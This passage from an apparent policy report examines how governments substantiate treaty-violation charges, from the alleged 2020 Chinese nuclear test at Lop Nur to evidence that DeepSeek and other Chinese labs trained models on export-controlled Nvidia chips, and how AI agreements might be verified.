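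The United States supplied its first evidence on February 17. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute in Washington that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. According to Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he had looked at additional data and saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but "a singular explosion."

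In a fuller statement that day, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18 Greenwich time, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said that they were far below the 500-ton level and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from these data alone. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometers apart. That does not obviously fit a single explosion, but location estimates for such weak events can be badly wrong.

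NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also examined the 2020 signal. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions and mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze the ground as they travel. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which typically produces stronger shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. NORSAR found strong compressional waves, as expected from an explosion, but cautioned that earthquakes can look similar when the observations come mostly from one good station. It could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

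Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, said he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" and thought the event could still have been natural (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

The seismologist Ivan Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings from June 21 to 23, 2020. He searched them for matches with the recorded waves of earlier events nearby, a method that can reveal events too weak for ordinary processing. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists 30 events in an area slightly larger than France that includes Lop Nur, 12 of them on the day of the alleged test. Kitov did not identify any of the 30 as a nuclear test, and a computer produced the list without the analyst review that the CTBTO normally requires.

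Kitov's results show that small tremors are common in the region. Most of the 30 events happened between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. Greenwich time, which he takes as a hint that they came from mining and other industry. The event at 9:18 falls within those hours, so its timing is not unusual for a small tremor in Xinjiang, though this doesn't show that it was a mine blast.

### How decoupling works

A nuclear device set off deep underground in close contact with rock drives a strong shock into the ground. If the device sits in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas expands into the empty space first and pushes on the walls more gently, so the ground shakes much less. Engineers call this decoupling, and the United States and the Soviet Union both tried it with nuclear explosions.

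How much decoupling muffles the signal depends on the rock and the shape of the space. According to Liang, a 2012 report by the U.S. National Academies listed a factor of 70, in a salt dome, as the best result on record and estimated factors of 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov gives 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like spaces. Dando thought a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT without decoupling.

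| Where the explosion took place | Muffling factor | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|
| In contact with rock | 1 | 20 tons |
| In a tunnel-shaped space | 5 to 10 | 100 to 200 tons |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 400 to 800 tons |
| In a large cavity in salt | Up to 70 | Up to 1,400 tons |

The same recording could therefore come from explosions of very different sizes or from a small earthquake. Yeaw would not say how large the test was.

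DiNanno's claim that China used decoupling also makes the charge hard to disprove, because the accuser can say that decoupling muffled a weak seismic signal. The claim may be true, but outsiders need other evidence to tell a hidden test from no test.

Even a clear seismic signal would not have proved a nuclear test. Seismographs can help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but they can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. The usual proof is radioactive gas or dust that has escaped from the ground. Kitov notes that vaporized material can seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismographs missed. The United States has not published any evidence of radioactive material from June 2020.

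### Looking for confirmation in satellite images

In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, CSIS analysts Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and reported no significant activity or changes. They also searched public earthquake databases and found no event at the site. The only notable one was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometers away, an hour and 20 minutes after the event that Yeaw later described.

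They were right to call their findings inconclusive. China could have conducted the test elsewhere on the site, or in that tunnel without leaving marks on the surface. The database search also missed the two small events that the CTBTO later announced, so the public catalogs were not sensitive enough to rule out a test.

A decoupled test might leave other traces. Kitov estimates that hiding a test of about 1,000 tons takes a cavity some 20 meters in radius, which would mean removing about 33,000 cubic meters of rock. A satellite could see a pile that size. But the two images would look the same if the digging had finished before March 2020, and the alleged test may have been much smaller.

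Rodgers and Bermudez write that Lop Nur, which is built into a salt lake, has suitable geology for decoupling. Liang reports that China's past tests there took place in granite and other rock. Liang's point matters more, because decoupling works best in thick salt deposits deep underground, and the dry bed of a salt lake is not such a deposit.

The images from Ukraine were far more useful because an army of more than 100,000 takes weeks to assemble and cannot be hidden in a tunnel. Open-source confirmation works best for large things that stay in view, such as that army or the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the event at Lop Nur would have lasted less than a second. Images can still provide context. Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that China had expanded the test site in recent years and dug at least one new tunnel. That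 makes the American charge more plausible, but a country might dig the same tunnel for legal subcritical experiments.

### The false alarm of 1997

Outsiders want the data partly because of a suspected Russian nuclear test in 1997. On August 16 of that year, seismographs recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site around the same time, and officials suspected a test. They raised the matter with Russia, and newspapers reported the suspicion within two weeks, just before President Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate.

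Seismologists outside the government had access to recordings of the event. They concluded that it had taken place under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the test site, and that it looked like an earthquake. In November, after consulting outside experts, the CIA announced that the event had not been a nuclear test.

The officials in 1997 seem to have been sincere, and they had secret information that outsiders lacked. That information misled them because activity at a test site and an unrelated tremor had happened close together. The case against China also combines an active test site with a small tremor. The 2020 tremor was weaker than the one in 1997, so outsiders have less evidence to analyze.

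Data helped again in 2022, when a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings of it from central Asia with older ones and found that it resembled the region's earthquakes more than China's past nuclear tests. Such a comparison is much harder for the 2020 event, which was two magnitudes smaller and so produced waves about 100 times smaller.

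### What remained classified

Yeaw published the least secret part of the American case. The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the CTBTO's network, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, and the CTBTO shares its data with the countries that have signed the treaty, including China. Citing the station revealed nothing about American sources and methods, so the need to protect them can't explain why the United States did not mention the recording earlier.

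Some of DiNanno's claims must have come from something other than seismic data, which cannot show that the Chinese military believed it was breaking a commitment, or what yields it had planned for future tests. He may have relied on signals intelligence, documents or a human source, or he may have presented an analyst's inference as fact. When Brumfiel asked Yeaw whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings, Yeaw declined to answer.

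If someone inside the Chinese program supplied the planned yields, the United States had a strong reason to withhold the report itself, because few people would know such figures. But DiNanno had already revealed to Chinese investigators, through his speech, that the Americans knew something about them. He put sensitive intelligence at some risk to give the public a number it could not check.

The United States could probably have released more about the seismic evidence, including its analysis of the recording and comparisons with known earthquakes and mine blasts nearby. A detailed analysis might show China which features of a muffled explosion American scientists can recognize, and so help it hide the next one better. That risk would justify leaving out some methods, but hardly the whole comparison. The comparison alone could not have proved that the explosion was nuclear.

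### Why the charge came in 2026

American scientists may have needed years to understand the event. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the U.S. National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, conducted experiments between 2021 and 2023 to learn what signals small, hidden explosions produce. They suggest the results might have helped analysts interpret the data from June 2020. Yeaw's reference to additional data fits this explanation, but no official has confirmed the explanation.

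The timing of the disclosure fits the political calendar better. In October 2025 President Trump said the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. DiNanno spoke the next day and brought up the Chinese test while explaining what Trump had meant.

A former senior American official told CNN that the government had declassified information about the alleged 2020 test. Declassification made the release legal but does not explain its timing, and nothing public suggests that the information had become safer to release by that February.

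The Biden administration did not accuse China of a specific test. It may have found the evidence too weak. It may also have worried, as officials had about India in the 1970s, that publicizing a violation would weaken the rule. The documents that could show why are still secret.

### Belief and the American interest in testing

China used the timing to its advantage. Liang reports that its foreign ministry called the charge a "fabrication of pretexts" for the United States to resume its own tests. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Trump's announcement had already led President Putin to order his military to develop options for resuming tests, while China reaffirmed its moratorium.

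American officials kept linking the alleged Chinese test to the resumption of American testing. Yeaw repeated the accusation against China on February 23, a week after he had indicated that Trump was serious about testing, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. In August he said that suspected Chinese tests justified preparing to resume American ones (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*).

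In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists had already complained, in *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, that the State Department was offering little evidence for its accusations while the first Trump administration hinted at a return to testing.

Zhao took the American claims seriously because they seemed consistent with years of activity at Lop Nur and because secret intelligence might support them. The second reason required him to trust the government about evidence he had not seen. An accuser's motive does not make a charge false, but it matters a great deal when officials ask for that kind of trust, and here they were using the accusation to justify something the president already wanted to do.

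The accusation is a weak argument for American tests even if it is true. By the usual count, the United States has conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45. Rodgers and Bermudez argue that if everyone resumed testing, America's adversaries would learn more than the United States.

### Private talks and a proposal for visits

After the public charge, the two governments also discussed testing in private. An American delegation was due to meet Chinese officials in Geneva in the last week of February, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). In April Yeaw said the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" that covered nuclear testing, but according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026), diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed.

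In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had been "quietly holding talks with China" about its nuclear arsenal, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, the American side had asked China to respond to the accusation of secret tests, according to Williams's *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (2026). The *Journal*'s report appeared as President Xi Jinping visited the White House.

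In the SALT commission and the dispute over the Russian cruise missile, the United States had protested privately before making public accusations. It seems to have done the reverse with China, at least for the 2020 test. China had already denied the charge publicly, so its diplomats would have found it hard to admit anything in Geneva.

On September 30 the NNSA set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at the Nevada test site, surrounded by seismometers, electromagnetic sensors and devices to sample gas. The NNSA (2026) said the experiment would help the United States detect decoupled explosions, "the type of test" it had determined China conducted in June 2020. If American scientists can publish what they learn, other countries may be able to judge the next suspicious signal for themselves. The experiment also illustrates the problem with the published evidence, which is that an underground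 explosion at a nuclear test site is not necessarily a nuclear test.

On October 6, CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed a more direct remedy, visits to each other's nuclear sites, and that China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The sites discussed were American national laboratories and similar Chinese facilities. Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, adds that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, and that China still refused any talks that might limit its arsenal. In February, Rodgers and Bermudez had recommended exchange visits to the American, Chinese and Russian test sites.

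It is unclear how far the plan for reciprocal nuclear site visits went. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. But *Эксперт оценил планы США и Китая по взаимным визитам на ядерные объекты* (Feshchuk, 2026) reported on November 2 that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, had denied that China was discussing any such exchange. The article also quoted Gerald Brown, who studies the Chinese military, as "not especially optimistic" about the plan, though he called it a potential glimmer of hope.

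Visits to laboratories would not settle what happened in June 2020. Even a visit to the right tunnel might not settle it, because the radioactive gases inspectors would most like to find decay within days or weeks, and more than six years have passed. Visits to the test sites could do more to discourage future tests, and each country could show the other its tunnels without revealing what its intelligence services know.

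## Intelligence on AI chips and data centers

No treaty limits the development of AI, so no government can yet accuse another of violating one. The closest diplomatic arrangement is an agreement that the United States and China announced in September 2026, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington. They will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence," and open a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

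The available evidence comes from proposals for future agreements and from disputes over American export controls, which have barred the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China since 2022. The controls are American law, not a treaty, and China opposes them, but American officials who say that a Chinese company has banned chips must still decide how much evidence to show. Officials would probably face the same choice under an AI agreement, because developers need thousands of these chips to train a leading model, and counting chips is one of the few practical ways to limit training.

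### The charges against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, shook stock markets in early 2025 with models that rivaled some of the best American ones. It said it had trained one of them, V3, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia could sell the H800, a weaker version of the H100, to China until October 2023.

In June 2025 an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded or give further details (Taipei Times, 2025). Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s.

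Outsiders could not settle the question, partly because the official gave no number. Asia Times reported that an American AI executive had said, without offering evidence, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. It also reported that the research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated about 10,000.

In December 2025 the news site The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that smugglers had installed Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips in data centers in countries that permitted their sale. After the companies that developed the servers had inspected the equipment, the smugglers took it apart and shipped it to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of such "phantom data centers." It called the idea far-fetched but said it pursued every tip, Gizmodo reported.

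On February 23, 2026, a senior Trump administration official made the charge more specific, saying that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, which were "likely" at its data center in Inner Mongolia, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but declined to say how the government knew about the chips or how DeepSeek had obtained them.

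DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. The Chinese embassy criticized export controls in general without denying the specific claim.

The details helped DeepSeek look for a leak more than they helped the public check the charge. Inner Mongolia is larger than France and Spain combined, so naming it gave outsiders little idea where to look. DeepSeek knew which building the official meant and who worked there. The remark about removing technical signs was even riskier if it came from an intercepted conversation or an employee, because few people would have discussed such a plan. But the remark may have been a guess that any analyst could make.

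The charge came while the administration was deciding how freely to let Chinese companies buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, and two former Biden officials immediately cited it as an argument against the sales. No public evidence shows that the official made the charge to influence that decision, but readers had to take the word of an unnamed person in a government divided over the issue.

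DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire, one of those former officials, pointed out that DeepSeek did not identify the chips used to train V4 in its technical paper, although it had done so for V3. The omission is consistent with the American charge, but also with a wish to draw attention to Huawei's chips, since DeepSeek had optimized V4 to run on them, reportedly at Beijing's direction.

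### Traces in the published model

Stronger confirmation came in November 2026 from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Will DePue analyzed only the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a model) that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had published for anyone to download.

Before training a new model, a developer fills it with random numbers. A chip generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. DePue recovered these traces and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for the ones that reproduced them.

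The smaller version of V4 matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and the larger one matched a Blackwell with 152. In a search of that size, the best match produced by chance should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The matches for the six suspect models, from four Chinese companies, were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For the smaller V4, DePue reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips and ruled out specially configured AMD chips, the only alternative he had identified.

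DeepSeek could have generated the starting numbers on Blackwells and trained the model on something else, but it had no obvious reason to. The American official had spoken two months before DeepSeek published the weights, so the government probably learned about the chips in some other way. DePue's finding is therefore good independent evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells.

DePue acknowledged that the weights cannot show where the chips were, how DeepSeek got access to them or whether anyone broke the law, so his finding does not support the rest of the charge. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Chinese companies may generally rent banned chips in other countries if neither the chips' owner nor the owner's parent company is headquartered in China. Some purchases may also have been legal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump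 officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that officials worried about a gap in the rules that let Chinese firms acquire Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad. No public evidence has confirmed that DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia.

DePue's disclosure also made his method easier to evade. A company that has read his analysis can generate the random numbers on an older chip next time, and the fingerprint will point to the wrong hardware. But other researchers can still check his work, because DeepSeek cannot take back the copies of V4 people have already downloaded.

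### What smuggling cases have shown in court

Prosecutors have to show their evidence, and the chip cases suggest they can often do so without exposing spies. In December 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling after they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. Investigators had traced more than $50 million in payments to China.

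Other cases remain allegations. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud. According to court papers reported by Asia Times, two of them falsely told the server makers Dell and Super Micro that the servers they bought would not go to unauthorized recipients, then shipped them to Malaysia and possibly elsewhere. News reports linked the servers to DeepSeek, but a conviction for lying to Dell would not prove that any chips reached a DeepSeek data center.

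In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with smuggling servers to China. A Bangkok firm in the case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that they would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone could do this calculation with public figures, and it makes the official explanation hard to believe.

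These cases show that smugglers operate on a scale that could have supplied DeepSeek, but not that anyone did. Prosecutors can reach a broker in Texas or Singapore much more easily than a buyer in China, so courts are least likely to examine the final delivery.

### Finding computers that nobody has declared

A government could look for hidden chips in several ways. The table compares what it would give away by publishing each kind of evidence.

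| Evidence | What publication could reveal | How easily the violator could respond | Open substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and shipping records | The supplier, broker or customs office that held the record | Easily for the next order, by using new shell companies | Trade statistics, tenders, court papers |
| Money flows | The bank or payment system under watch | Fairly easily, though large purchases still need financing | Loan and leasing documents |
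| Power use | Access to a utility's data | Slowly, by building private generators or spreading out the chips | Visible substations and cooling equipment, planning documents |
| Satellite and infrared images | How much detail the sensors capture | Slowly for a large building, easily for a few racks | Commercial images |
| Intercepts | The channel and perhaps the speakers | Within days, by changing phones or ciphers | Almost none |
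| Access to networks | The flaw or account that let the service in | Within hours of finding it | Very little, apart from traces in published models |

Trade data is the best open substitute for secret shipping records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

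Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, found a much larger gap between Taiwan and China, with China reporting 75 times as much in imports of Taiwanese servers as Taiwan reported sending. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade between the two. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export.

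The price of the servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia is better evidence of smuggling. They cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues consider far too much for ordinary machines. The researchers also said that they had many private sources but would show only public data. Their firm thus protected its sources as governments do, and the public data let it publish a strong case without exposing anyone.

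Financial records can sometimes identify the buyer when trade statistics cannot. In November 2026 Bloomberg News found documents that a Shanghai company had submitted to borrow 96 million yuan (about $14 million) against its computer hardware. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a serial number in the documents identified a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center.

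Similar filings concern Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 the U.S. government said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In November financing documents indicated that Moonshot was renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If accurate, they support the American charge better than any public evidence does in DeepSeek's case, because they place the chips in China.

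This kind of record may not remain available. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) used a different kind of record, and Chinese institutions learn from each such story to leave the chip's name out of the next document. The government can also close its databases to foreigners. Open evidence doesn't have to be withheld to protect a spy, but journalists can lose access to it, just as intelligence agencies can lose an intercepted phone line.

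Satellites would struggle to find a cluster like DeepSeek's. DePue estimates that training the larger V4 took about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. At 72 chips and roughly 130 kilowatts per rack, 2,500 chips would fill 35 racks and need about five megawatts with cooling. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, almost 5,000 times what the cluster would need. Other published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so a discrepancy of five megawatts would not be evidence of a hidden cluster.

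Images and power data are more useful for detecting a secret complex of hundreds of megawatts, because it needs large substations and cooling equipment. Even then, they show that a building uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, but analysts can't use them to distinguish banned Nvidia servers from legal Huawei ones.

To identify the chips, a government usually needs documents, intercepts, access to the company's network or someone who has been in the building. These are the most fragile sources in the table, and they have the fewest open substitutes. So an official who accuses a company of running particular chips in a particular place may have a sound reason for refusing to explain how the government knows. But that reason doesn't cover every detail. After DeepSeek released V4, American officials could have published an analysis like DePue's, which would have supported their claim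 without exposing any secret source. They might have preferred to keep the technique secret so that it would work again, but DePue has now published it.

### Why the evidence exposes companies

In the older disputes, the people at risk were mostly spies and intelligence officers. But much of the intelligence on chips is in the records of private firms, which show who ordered a server, where it was delivered and who called for repairs. Cloud companies also know which customers rent their machines and how heavily they use them.

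A single published fact can lead back to one of these firms. Bloomberg used a serial number in the Shanghai loan documents to trace the rack to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server maker (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). This does not show that Gigabyte did anything wrong, since a reseller may have misled it. But if an American official had published the number from a secret report, the smugglers could have followed the same trail to look for the source, and might have narrowed the suspects to one distributor and a technician.

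Governments also depend on these firms to keep helping. If a cloud company in Malaysia reports a suspicious customer and an official repeats the details in public, its other customers will wonder what it reports about them. Its Chinese customers may leave or sue, and the Chinese authorities can pressure any staff it has in China. Other companies may then decide not to look closely at their own customers.

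Firms may also withhold evidence to protect themselves. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote in January 2026 that documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia showed the company had given DeepSeek extensive technical help. He said DeepSeek's models later reached the Chinese military. A company has an obvious commercial reason to keep such documents private. An official who says he is withholding them to protect a source might also be sparing an important American company embarrassment, and outsiders would hear the same explanation either way.

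The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, shows why relying on the seller is awkward. The U.S. government needed Nvidia's help to count the chips, but Nvidia had sold them and stood to suffer if they were missing. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find another 50,000. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia's lawyer also contacted the officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

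### Evidence that all parties could see

Researchers designing possible AI agreements have tried to avoid this problem by having the parties produce evidence together. Ben Harack and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance.

The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify such agreements. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The methods deliberately overlap, so a cheater who defeated one would still face the others.

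An earlier paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023), proposes a way to monitor AI training without revealing a company's model. Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to account for the snapshots with a record of its training runs. A snapshot that matched none of the declared runs would be evidence of a violation, obtained from equipment both sides had accepted.

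Such a system depends on knowing where the chips are. Suppose a country registers 100,000 chips and secretly moves 2,000 of them. Inspectors pick 150 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. The chance that they pick none of the missing ones is 0.98 to the 150th power, or about 5 percent, so they have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion. They need no intelligence for this check, and the accused government can watch them carry it out.

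A single inspection would not defeat the scheme The Information described, in which smugglers moved the chips after the inspectors left. Inspectors would have to return unannounced, or the chips would have to keep reporting their location. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometers away.

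Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date. It also cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to identify a building but easily accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from Shanghai. A smuggler can disconnect a chip, but its failure to respond would give inspectors a reason to ask where it went.

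China probably would not accept a system that an American company controls. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American calls for location tracking. The two countries would have to build or examine the devices together, and each would worry that the other had hidden something in them. This is another case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off.

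The proposals still leave national intelligence with the hardest job, finding chips that never entered the register. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, treats remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence as national technical means, a wider use of the term than in arms control treaties, and describes ways to evade each. Baker and colleagues analyze only work that uses thousands of high-end chips, and they warn that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

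Smaller clusters would be much harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about as much electricity as a small restaurant. No satellite could detect them, so the coalition would have to find them at the factory or the port, or learn of them from someone who had seen them.

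A government that learned of a hidden cluster could pass the tip to inspectors, as governments have done with the IAEA. But a few racks of servers are much easier to move than a reactor. If inspectors arrived several days after asking for access, they might find an empty room, and the violator would know someone had revealed the site.

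## Intelligence from people inside AI laboratories

Much of what an AI agreement might restrict consists of software, documents and decisions inside a company, which leave no trace like a chip's shipping records or a data center's power use. An agreement might allow a company to train models for drug discovery but ban training models that design better AI, and the same chips in the same building could do either. Baker and colleagues judged, in their paper on verifying AI agreements, that measuring a data center's power use is too coarse to enforce a ban on one particular kind of training.

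Test results are even harder to see from outside. If a rule requires a company to report that its new model can help someone build a biological weapon, the only evidence of a violation may be one internal document. A company can also use a model privately for months, for example to speed up its own research, before its public actions reveal that the model exists.

Will DePue could identify the chips behind DeepSeek's V4 because DeepSeek had published the weights. Outsiders cannot examine a model that never leaves the company. If the company also keeps its most sensitive work on computers with no internet connection, a person inside may be the only source.

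### How few people know

Developers often publish the names of the people who worked on a model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, including 222 core contributors. In their proposal for an agreement on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on DeepSeek's V3 paper. They also cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget.

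Companies define "contributor" differently, and their lists leave out many people who might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues describe who would know about each kind of violation. Building a secret data center involves construction crews, guards, chip suppliers and accountants as well as researchers. Lying about how a model was trained leaves fewer traces outside the laboratory and has fewer witnesses, namely the researchers who worked on it, the officials who ordered the lie and anyone who helped fool the inspectors.

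The number of witnesses may shrink further as AI systems take over engineering work. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They acknowledge that a violator could remove this behavior, though the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

### What an access log reveals

Companies can record who opened which file and when, and these records can help investigators, as they did in the case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. American prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing secrets about Google's AI computing systems, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account for about a year without Google noticing. In late 2023 the company learned that he had presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of a startup.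 It then searched his network history and found the uploads. Ding was not an informant, but a company looking for one could run the same search.

American laboratories have also limited what their own employees can learn. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting," under which only people admitted to a project could discuss it in shared office space. The company also kept some technology on offline computers and put fingerprint scanners on some doors. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its models' weights now required the approval of two people. These measures are sensible protection against theft, but restricting a project to a known group also makes it easier for the company to identify an informant.

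Suppose a laboratory with 200 technical employees secretly uses a new model to design its successor, which an agreement forbids. Sixty people belong to the project group. The model completes 71 percent of the tasks in an internal test of research ability. A week later, someone finds a mistake and corrects the figure to 74 percent. In all, 25 people open the page with the result, eight of them before the correction.

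| What the accusing government publishes | People who could have supplied it |
|---|---|
| The laboratory is using a secret model to design the next one | 60 |
| The secret model did well on the internal test | 25 |
| The secret model scored 71 percent | 8 |

At the missile plant in the earlier example, investigators would have had to work out who knew both the site and the date. At the laboratory, they can search the log and have eight names in minutes. The accuser should leave out the exact score, because it adds little to the public case when nobody outside the laboratory can check it.

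The log can also cast suspicion on the wrong people. If one of the eight mentioned the score at lunch, the source may be someone who isn't on the list. In a company where people talk freely about their work, more people could be the source than the log lists, which gives the source some protection. Strict project groups remove much of that protection.

### Travel limits and recruitment

China has been making it harder for its AI researchers to go abroad. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported that leading AI professionals at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel overseas. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that had begun at DeepSeek.

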